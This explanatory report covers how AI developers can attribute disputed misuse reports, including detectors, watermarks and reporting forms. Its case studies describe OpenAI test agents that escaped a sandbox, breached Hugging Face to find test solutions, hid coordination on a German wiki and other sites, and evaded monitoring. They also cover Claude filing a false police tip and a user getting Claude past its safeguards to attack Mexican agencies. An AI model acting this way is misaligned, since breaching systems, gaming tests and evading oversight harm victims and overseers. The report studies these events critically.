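# How AI developers should handle misuse reports they cannot verify

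## What a disputed misuse report claims, and how a developer can check it

A misuse report is a claim, sent to an AI developer, that someone used its model to cause harm or that the model itself caused harm. The sender, or reporter, may be a victim, a researcher, a journalist or an anonymous stranger. Often neither the reporter nor the developer can show that the model was involved, because the reporter has the harmful picture, letter or recording but cannot see the developer's systems, and the developer can see only its own systems. The developer still has to triage the reports, which means deciding which to act on first, how far to investigate them and what to do in the meantime.

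An invented report shows the difficulty:

> On Tuesday my father got a message that seemed to come from me, asking for £2,000 for the hospital. It included a picture of my car wrecked at the roadside. He paid, but there had been no crash. Your image generator made that picture. Please ban whoever did this and tell me who it was.

The sender signs with a full name and writes from a free e-mail address.

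### Four claims in one message

The message contains four claims, some of which could be true even if others are false: that the harm happened, that AI was involved, that this developer's model was the originating model (the one that produced the picture), and that the reporter is the daughter in the story.

Some of the report's claims may be true while others are false. The father may have lost his money to a fraudster who took a photograph of a real wreck from a news site and changed the number plate in an ordinary photo editor, in which case the harm is real but AI had nothing to do with it. Or a competitor's model may have made the picture, and the daughter named the only image generator she had heard of. The picture may also come from this developer's model while the fraud is invented. For example, a user may have made the picture as a prop for a short film, and someone who wants that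 user's name may have written the report to get it. Even if everything else in the report is true, the sender may not be the daughter. A neighbour might write in her name because he expects the company to ignore a third party.

Different people hold the evidence for different claims. The father's bank records can show the payment. The picture file may show whether AI made it, and the developer's records may show whether its own model did. The developer can confirm who the reporter is only by contacting them. It is therefore best placed to check the claim about its model, but can't easily check whether anyone lost money.

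The claim that AI was used and the claim that a particular model was used are easily confused, because many tools address only the first. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) points out that programs that recognise AI-generated content generally cannot trace the model behind it. Attribution, which means tying a harm to its origin, involves finding both the model and the account or person that used it, and a developer can find one without finding the other.

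Some publicly recorded incidents have no known origin. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reviews 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mostly from news stories. About 90 of them (9.4%) had neither a named developer nor a named deployer. Of those, 80% involved deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures, video or speech of real people. In one case, an anonymous caller cloned a man's voice and persuaded two Canadian residents that their son needed money for legal fees. The database depends on what English-language media cover and what volunteers submit, so these percentages do not measure how common such cases are overall.

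### The means of checking

Account logs are the developer's records of what each account asked its model for and what the model returned. An investigator would search them for requests about wrecked cars in the days before the fraud and compare the results with the father's picture. This is the most direct way to find the account used, but it may not identify the person responsible, since a thief may have taken over the account or many employees may share it.

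To match stored outputs, a developer starts from the file instead of the request. It keeps past outputs, or short numerical fingerprints of them, and looks for the one nearest to the file, much as a reverse-image search does. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, the company's video generator, "with high accuracy". OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, so a new report about a Sora video would concern a discontinued product.

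A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer puts into generated content to recognise it later. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about how the file was made. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both. Its metadata follows C2PA, an industry standard, and can record the tool and the date, with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued the record. But taking a screenshot of the file, resizing it or uploading it can strip the metadata. Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark is in the picture itself and can survive more of these changes, though it carries less information.

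Since May 2026, anyone has been able to upload a picture to an OpenAI web page that checks it for both signals. The page now also accepts audio files and PDFs, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the European Union. The daughter could use this page before writing to the company. Some watermarks don't allow a public check. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) distinguishes schemes in which the developer publishes the verification key, so that anyone can test a text, from schemes in which it keeps the key secret. With a secret key, the reporter has to rely on a test that only the accused company can run.

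A detector is a program that estimates whether content came from AI, or from one company's model. It needs no hidden signal, because it looks for statistical traces that the generator leaves behind. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, built one for a common family of image generators. These models contain an autoencoder, a component that compresses a picture into a short code and expands it again. The method runs in four steps:

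1. Pass the suspect picture through the target model's autoencoder, then pass the result through again. Each pass changes the picture slightly.
2. Split each of the two changes into three colour channels and 16 bands, from coarse to fine detail, and measure the energy in every band: E₁ for the first change, E₂ for the second.
3. Compute z = log E₁ − log E₂ for each channel and band. A positive z means that the second pass altered that band less than the first did.
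4. Compare the resulting 48 numbers with those of pictures that certainly came from the model and, where the investigator has them, pictures from other models.

The pattern tends to differ between the model's own pictures and other pictures, and enough of the difference remains after compression to be useful. The researchers tested the score on pictures that had passed through three social platforms. When they had reference pictures from the target model alone, the score ranked a picture from that model above one from elsewhere about 86% of the time. With references from the competing models too, the figure rose to 97%. A developer facing a real complaint rarely has a complete list of competitors, so 86% is the more realistic figure. It is too low to settle an accusation by itself, because detectors both miss pictures from the model and flag pictures from elsewhere.

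Reproduction means making the system do again what the report describes. It works well for a researcher who has found a request that defeats a model's safeguards, but poorly for the daughter, who has a picture and no request to test. Models also vary their answers to the same request, so *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears. The paper adds that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Reproducing the harm therefore shows that the developer's model could have caused it, but several competitors' models may be able to produce it too. A failed attempt is also weak evidence that the model was not involved, because the developer may have changed it since the day in question.

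### Where the records are missing

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run a copy on private hardware without the developer seeing the requests. Watermarks help little because, as Wang and colleagues note, they require control over the model's parameters or how it generates output, and they cannot trace a model released without one.

Other gaps arise inside commercial services. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, which people can use through a website, a programming interface (API) or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. When someone uses Claude through another company's product, that company is Anthropic's customer and may be the only one that knows who the user is. Some business customers also have agreements that the developer will not keep their requests and outputs.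 For everyone else, records last only until the developer or the user deletes them.

| Situation | Account logs and stored outputs | Watermark and provenance metadata | Detector and reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, run privately | None at the developer | Present only if built in and not removed | Possible, since the developer has the model too |
| Access through another company's app | May lead only to the app company's account | Present if that route supports them | Possible, though reproduction may need the app's own instructions |
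| Customer whose data the developer does not keep | No requests or outputs | Present if the product adds them | Possible |
| Deleted records | Gone | Unaffected by the deletion | Possible while the developer can still run the old version |

Keeping more records would close some of these gaps, but it would also reduce the privacy of every user who has done nothing wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies log inputs, outputs, model versions and settings so that an investigator can trace what led to an incident. Under the same guidelines, companies should collect only what is strictly necessary. The paper notes this conflict and treats the right balance as an open problem. It also lists as an open problem how to divide the work of monitoring for incidents when the signs are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers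 and downstream developers.

Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly mentioned downstream attribution, which in NVIDIA's case means watermarks that let others trace an output to its models. That count understates what companies do, because OpenAI runs the public checking page even though its framework does not mention attribution. The comparison still suggests that most developers have not made attribution part of their published safety commitments.

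### Confirmed, excluded and undetermined

An attribution inquiry can reach three findings. "Confirmed" means evidence ties the harm to the developer's model, for example when the logs contain the father's picture, generated the evening before the fraud. "Excluded" means evidence rules the model out, for example when the same picture was online before the developer released any image generator. "Undetermined" means the evidence does neither, and a developer should expect to reach this finding often.

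A developer should not treat a failed search as proof that its product didn't make a picture. In the help page for its checking tool, OpenAI warns that a picture may have come from OpenAI even if the tool finds no signal. Someone may have made it before the signals existed or with an unsupported product, a platform may have stripped the metadata, or compression and cropping may have degraded the watermark.

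How far a negative result should move the developer depends on how likely the signal was to survive. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the developer's model made the picture, and s the probability that a picture from that model would still show a detectable watermark. If the check never gives a false hit, the probability after a negative result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

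Suppose p is 50%. If s is 0.9, as it might be for an untouched original file, the probability falls to about 9%. If s is 0.3, as it might be for a cropped screenshot that has passed through two messaging apps, the probability falls only to 41%. These values of s are illustrative, and in a real case the developer may know neither number well. But the formula shows why the developer should ask the father for the original file before drawing any conclusion from a screenshot.

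A log search can exclude the model only if the logs cover every product and every route of access for the whole period, the search would find edited copies of the output, and nobody outside the company could run the model. A company that finds no match in one product's logs and replies "this was not our model" is reporting the case as excluded when it is still undetermined.

A positive result from OpenAI's tool indicates that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file, but not who made it, why, or whether the content has been edited. The signal might also be forged. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* observes that the usual watermark guarantees protect well against mistaking honest human writing for AI output, but less well against someone deliberately trying to cause a false positive. A person with a grudge against a developer or one of its users would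 have a reason to do this.

The developer should therefore record a separate finding for each link. In the daughter's case, a watermark might confirm which model made the picture while the account stays undetermined, because the picture came through another company's app. That result would justify asking the app company to preserve its records, but not banning anyone.

### How reports reach developers now

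Some reports never lead to an inquiry. Wei and Heim (2026) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that not all developers give users or the public a way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened.

The FLARE-AI paper, by Longpre and colleagues, contains the most detailed survey of those forms. It compares 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, most of them as they stood in the second half of 2025. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous: Anthropic's form on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, the form of the CERT Coordination Center (a security team at Carnegie Mellon University) and that of the AI Incident Database. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's bug-bounty form to 53 on that of MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Most asked for the model's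 name but had no set field for its version or for how the user accessed it. Investigators need those two details to work out which logs to open.

Another problem for the daughter is that most of the developers' forms are meant for security researchers. Three of the four forms in the survey take reports of vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Only OpenAI's "Report Content" form takes complaints about harmful content from ordinary users. There are other ways to report, such as Anthropic's e-mail address for user safety, but a victim has to find them.

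This research tradition grew out of the needs of outside experts. A 2025 paper with 34 authors, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, builds on several years of earlier work, and Longpre and Appel summarise its proposals. The paper asks for a standard flaw report that gives the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. It also asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it concerns. These proposals are modelled on software security, where flaw reports have been handled this way for decades.

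FLARE-AI turns much of that proposal into a working form. It requires six things:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kind of impact
- a time stamp

Contact details are optional, after experts objected that requiring them would deter anonymous reporters. This makes the fourth claim harder to check, since a developer cannot question someone it cannot reach. Reporters may also mark the model as "unknown" so they don't have to guess. Another optional field is for a session identifier, a code for one conversation that lets the developer find the right log directly. This will help users who report their own chats with a model, but the daughter has no such code because the session belonged to the fraudster.

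The form's main novelty is routing. Once the reporter names a system, the software suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of form-filling. At its release on 1 July 2026, the tool was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations received reports from it. The design has a further weakness for disputed reports, because its suggestions depend on which system the reporter names. If the daughter names the wrong company, the software will suggest the wrong company. Sending the report to several developers would help if each checked its own records.

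Reporters using FLARE-AI must first say whether the matter involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If it does, FLARE-AI blocks the normal form and directs them to the proper authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime, even as evidence, and child-safety experts feared that a reporting tool would spread it. Some of them suggested sending the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and submitting a report without the material through FLARE-AI. FLARE-AI's stricter rule protects reporters and recipients, but it also prevents developers from learning through FLARE-AI about a model that may still be producing such images. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database offered any guidance on reports involving this material.

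Automatic monitoring alone cannot make up for poor reporting channels. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. These incidents were service failures, not misuse, and the serious ones involved slow or degraded performance, failed deployments and faulty answers. The paper attributes the high share partly to immature products, since nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much misuse monitors miss. In the daughter's case, though, a monitor would have had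 little to catch, because a request for a picture of a wrecked car looks harmless and the fraud took place afterwards, on her father's phone.

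## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: a victim and a developer who did not know whose model it was

A misuse report may not identify the model involved, even when it comes from a company with its own security team. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands and reacting to the results, broke into part of its production systems. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but could not tell which model was responsible. The agents were OpenAI's, but when OpenAI heard about the break-in, it asked only whether its own data was affected.

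### From the break-in to the admission

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The test, called ExploitGym, was supposed to run in isolation, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the test, and compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

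Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish, and that it did not know which model the attacker had used. It thought the model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Both possibilities were wrong, because there was no outside attacker. The best clue was the agents' software, which looked to Hugging Face like a framework for security research.

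Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had a suspect. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that after OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

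Hugging Face in effect reported the attribution as undetermined by publishing "not known", and a guess could have done damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, expects that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, but the later technical report gives the 17th.) Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on an internal server that supplies software packages to OpenAI's research systems. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37. OpenAI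 says nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face.

The link emerged on 20 July from a routine request. The agents had been storing data in an account on an outside service, which the technical report calls Organization 1. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files OpenAI had preserved from that account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

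OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The technical report attributes most of the activity to the prototype. Nobody outside OpenAI had a copy of the prototype to compare against, so they could not have identified it with a detector or by reproducing its behaviour.

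### What each side could see

| Records | Holder | What they could show | What they could not show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | What the intruder did on its systems, and when | Who ran the intruder |
| Agent logs from an outside server the agents had used | Hugging Face, which retrieved them while stopping the attack | The agents' commands and their answers to the test | Whose test it was, unless someone recognised a name in them |
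| Logs of test runs, and notes the agents left for one another | OpenAI | What its agents had done and which credentials they had collected | Whether the activity matched the attack Hugging Face had seen |
| Files from the Organization 1 account | OpenAI | That the agents held Hugging Face credentials | That Hugging Face had seen an attacker take the same ones |

Hugging Face knew a great deal about the attack but little about the attacker, while OpenAI knew whose agents were misbehaving but not yet how far they had gone. Each company needed a detail from the other to see why information it already had was important.

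The server name was stronger evidence than the credential match. The agents had collected many credentials that were exposed on the public internet, including 14 from a single public dataset, and another attacker could have found some of those too. OpenAI therefore says the credential match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. By contrast, an unrelated attack would be unlikely to involve an internal OpenAI server. An attacker could plant such a server name to frame a company, but OpenAI's own records matched it.

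The record is incomplete even in this confirmed case. In the later analysis that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reconstructed the roughly 17,600 actions it was "able to recover" and deciphered most of the agents' encrypted commands. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt its package server in early July, before the break-in, although it says it preserved the old server's storage. The two companies could still confirm that OpenAI was involved, because a few distinctive matches are enough to link an attack to a developer. Ruling out OpenAI's involvement would have required much more complete records.

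Safeguards on commercial models also slowed the victim's inquiry. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. After the attribution, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted security teams. A developer could offer such help much earlier, without knowing whose model caused the harm.

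### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before 17 July. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately were exchanging notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue.

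After another alert on 5 July, responders found evidence of administrator-level access to the package server and took it offline. Security tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand its significance.

In May, OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face access tokens that other people had left exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity it found on 26 May is connected to the July attack. But a search of its records on 17 July for contact between its agents and Hugging Face could have found activity from both May and the previous week. OpenAI's account mentions no such search before 20 July, and it is unclear how quickly staff could have run one.

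OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report OpenAI published the same day uses the weaker "could have".

The difference may matter in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own, so the allegation is about fault rather than attribution.

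### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI says it is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run, coordinate notices to affected parties or approve a restart.

OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning text that models write before they act. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or in tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

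This 30-minute rule sets in advance what happens while the facts are still unknown. On 27 June, staff saw no need to stop the run, so they let it continue. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to do that, at least after a severe alert.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic for the next incident, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reports that in OpenAI's own tests of Astra, its next model, the chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

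OpenAI says the new escalation protocol will cover problems found by automated monitoring or by employees, but does not mention reports from outsiders. Yet in July, Hugging Face's reply allowed OpenAI to connect the two investigations.

### The German wiki

On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter described a second case in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had searched the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They found that agents had turned DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers, into a message board for sharing test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Counts of the posts range from 15,000 to 18,000. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that the agents used 3,700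 different names.

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs, so they relied on several weaker clues:

- **Names.** About half the accounts had names suggesting a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name.
- **Network.** Public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, the researchers told Seetharaman and Satter. OpenAI sometimes uses this cloud service, but so do many other companies.
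- **Content.** The agents worked at superhuman speed on technical questions like those in AI companies' tests. This points to an AI developer without showing which one.
- **Visitors.** The site's logs showed repeated visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI staff.

The visits are the hardest of these clues to explain away, but what they suggest depends on when they happened. Seetharaman and Satter say they came after the episode, when OpenAI staff might have been looking into something they had heard about. In Nolan's account, the activity stopped abruptly after the visits, which would suggest that OpenAI found its agents there and shut them down. Willison dates the first posts to 24 May and about 13,000 edits to the week from 16 June. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, then resumed for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

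Before publication, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, since both Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. The complaint was fair because a developer needs dates and account names to search its records. After publication, OpenAI confirmed the incident, so the attribution no longer depends on the researchers' clues.

The date OpenAI learned of the incident is still disputed. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and Nolan notes that the company's statement gave no date. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, which EU law can require, but would not say when. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

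Part of the wiki's record was gone by the time the researchers found the site in late August. A moderator had begun deleting the posts as spam on 2 June. The moderator had no reason to think that spam on a quiet website might be evidence about an AI company. The agents responded to later deletions by making backup pages, which may have saved some of the evidence.

### More websites, and more than 100 notices

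The wiki gave other investigators odd names and repeated phrases to search for. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for them elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the online group he belongs to traced likely activity to at least 14 websites.

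News organisations differed in how confidently they linked these discoveries to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) wrote of agents "seemingly built by OpenAI". Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) attributed the activity to OpenAI outright, citing six sets of investigators and data Reuters had reviewed.

A matching phrase can link a new site to the wiki, and so to OpenAI, which has confirmed its role in the wiki. But a prankster could copy the names once they appeared in the news, so posts from before 4 September are better evidence than later ones. A careful investigator who had only text matches would call a site's link to OpenAI probable but undetermined until OpenAI compared the posts with its logs.

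The claim about the United Nations needs similar care. Hale (2026) reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, that the alleged scanning lasted three months. The number of scans shows how heavy the traffic was, but an investigator would need other evidence to identify who sent it, such as network addresses or matching entries in OpenAI's logs.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was searching those logs. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, which could take months. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity".

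These notices are stronger evidence of OpenAI's involvement than a match found by outsiders, because the company had the records and was reporting against its own interest. They do not show that every organisation suffered harm. OpenAI said that in some cases its models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked ideal restrictions.

The search also changed the known extent of the problem. On 28 July, OpenAI had mentioned a "small number" of cases in which agents used exposed credentials on other services, including four accounts connected with the Hugging Face attack. The September total covers a wider range of behaviour, so the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and it repeated this in October.

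### Late notices in Australia and Philadelphia

*OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* (Zahn) reports that four Australian government bodies were among those notified. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

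In a similar case in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

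The police had the tip all along, but it was marked as spam. They had no reason to suspect that a model was involved or to send Anthropic a misuse report, so Anthropic had to start the inquiry. A false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, whether or not they knew about the AI.

A developer can notify an affected organisation before finishing its investigation. It might say only that one of its agents appears to have contacted a particular website on a particular day, and ask the owner to keep its logs. Some early notices would prove mistaken, and recipients would have to spend time checking them. But the longer a developer waits, the more likely the recipient is to have deleted its logs.

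### What a developer's belief is worth

On 17 July OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. Nothing in its account suggests this was insincere. But an uninvolved developer would have done the same, so OpenAI's apparent belief gave Hugging Face almost no evidence of whose agents they were.

The formula for a negative watermark check also applies here, with s now the probability that a developer's search would detect its involvement. If the developer has not searched, s = 0, so the probability that it was involved does not change.

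Suppose one of ten developers is responsible, each is equally likely to be the one, and all ten say they know of no involvement. Each still has a 10% chance of being responsible. If one of them then runs a search that would have an 80% chance of finding its involvement if it were responsible, and finds nothing, its probability falls to about 2%. These numbers are illustrative, but in this example only the search changes the probability.

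The absence of an alarm counts as evidence when a developer's monitoring continuously covers the activity in question. In July, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the alert that started the company's investigation came six days after the attack ended. The lack of an alarm on 17 July was therefore weak evidence.

A more serious objection is that no company can review 50 petabytes each time a stranger accuses it. But the first search can be much smaller. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July included no server names, account names or credential fingerprints that another company could look up. If the two companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days earlier, while the agents were still active inside OpenAI. A report like the daughter's has fewer details to search for, perhaps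 only a picture and a date, but even those would allow a limited check.

These cases are also a skewed sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how often a developer's sincere denial is false. They became news because developers turned out to be involved, while a search that finds nothing is rarely reported. The cases do show that a sincere denial can be false even when the company's own records contain evidence of its involvement.

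When a developer does the search itself, outsiders still have to rely on its word. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that the researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, and excluded a separate compromise of its own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for continued access.

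A developer that tells a reporter it found no evidence that its model was involved should say which products, dates and records it searched, and which it could not search. The reporter can then judge how likely the search was to find any involvement. If the developer has not searched, it should say so rather than deny that its model was involved.

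## The Mexican government breach: misuse confirmed by the developers, harm denied by the agencies

Hugging Face knew that an intruder had broken into its systems, but not whose model was responsible. In a Mexican case reported in February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both found and banned accounts belonging to the intruder, but several of the supposed victims said that nobody had broken in.

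### What Gambit found and what it claimed

The report came from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup that had been testing new ways to observe hackers online. According to a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, Gambit found publicly available evidence of several attacks, including long conversations in which an unknown user asked Claude for help attacking Mexican government networks. Check Point, another security firm, writes that researchers recovered the material from servers the attacker controlled, so the attacker had probably left them exposed.

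Gambit first reported in late February that the intruder had taken 150 gigabytes of data over about a month, including 195 million taxpayer records, voter records and government employees' credentials. Its technical report of 10 April, as described in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government ... records*, added 15.5 million vehicle registrations and 3.6 million records of property owners. It put the campaign's length at two and a half months and attributed about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude.

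The figure of 195 million records cannot be a count of living taxpayers, because Mexico has about 130 million people. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, describes the records as covering "individuals and entities", which would include companies. If the records total 150 gigabytes, they average about 770 bytes each, or several lines of text. The two numbers are compatible if most of the records were short, but they are hard to reconcile with full tax files on everyone.

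Other details changed as the story spread. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) gives Gambit's early count as at least ten agencies, while the April report counts nine. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* says Gambit suggested a link to a foreign government, although Bloomberg had reported that Gambit's researchers did not believe there was one. A developer should therefore work from the original report and note which version it is answering. Anthropic and OpenAI replied in February, so their replies do not confirm figures that Gambit published in April.

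Gambit also stood to gain from publicity, since it announced its public launch and $61 million in funding on the day of the Bloomberg article. This doesn't make the report false, and Gambit must have known that the developers could check part of it against their own records. But it is a reason to scrutinize most closely the claims that made the story so big, such as the number of stolen records, because the developers' replies don't cover them.

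### What the replies settle

An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. The representative acknowledged that the user had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, though Claude had refused some requests. OpenAI said that it had identified attempts to break its usage policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts.

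Unlike the daughter in the invented report, Gambit had the text of the conversations. Anyone can forge a transcript, but searching Anthropic's account logs for a few distinctive sentences would be a quick and fairly reliable test, because an outsider could not easily plant matching entries there.

The replies concern three of the four claims in a misuse report. Nobody disputed the other claim, the reporter's identity, because Gambit published under its own name.

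| Reply | Did the harm happen? | Was AI involved? | Was it this developer's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: investigated and banned accounts | Open | Confirmed | Confirmed for Claude |
| OpenAI: banned accounts, tools refused | Open | Attempted use confirmed | Accounts confirmed, but the models' contribution is disputed |
| National electoral institute: no breach identified | Denied for its own systems | Open | Open |
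| Federal tax authority: rejected the reported breach | Denied for its own systems | Open | Open |
| Jalisco state government: only federal networks affected | Denied for the state | Open | Open |

Anthropic's reply is strong evidence that Claude was misused, because the company had the logs and was admitting that its safeguards had failed. It is much weaker evidence that data was stolen. The intruder used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands and read the results, so Anthropic's logs may contain data that came back from the agencies' servers. But the representative reportedly confirmed only the misuse. The logs alone might also not be enough for Anthropic to tell a real government network from a convincing copy.

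OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with Gambit's findings. According to the April report, the intruder used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn material from 305 internal servers into 2,597 written reports. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security firm that examined part of the material, also describes GPT models processing the collected data and producing structured text in Spanish. Both sides could be right if the models refused openly hostile requests but carried out ones that looked like ordinary document analysis. OpenAI would then have been describing only the attempts it recognised.

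The agencies' denials vary in strength. The electoral institute said it had not identified any breach or unauthorised access in recent months. SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation* reports that the tax authority also rejected the claim. Jalisco's government said only federal networks had been affected, which conflicts with the tax authority's denial unless Jalisco meant some other federal body. Michoacán, Tamaulipas and Monterrey's water utility did not immediately comment to Bloomberg.

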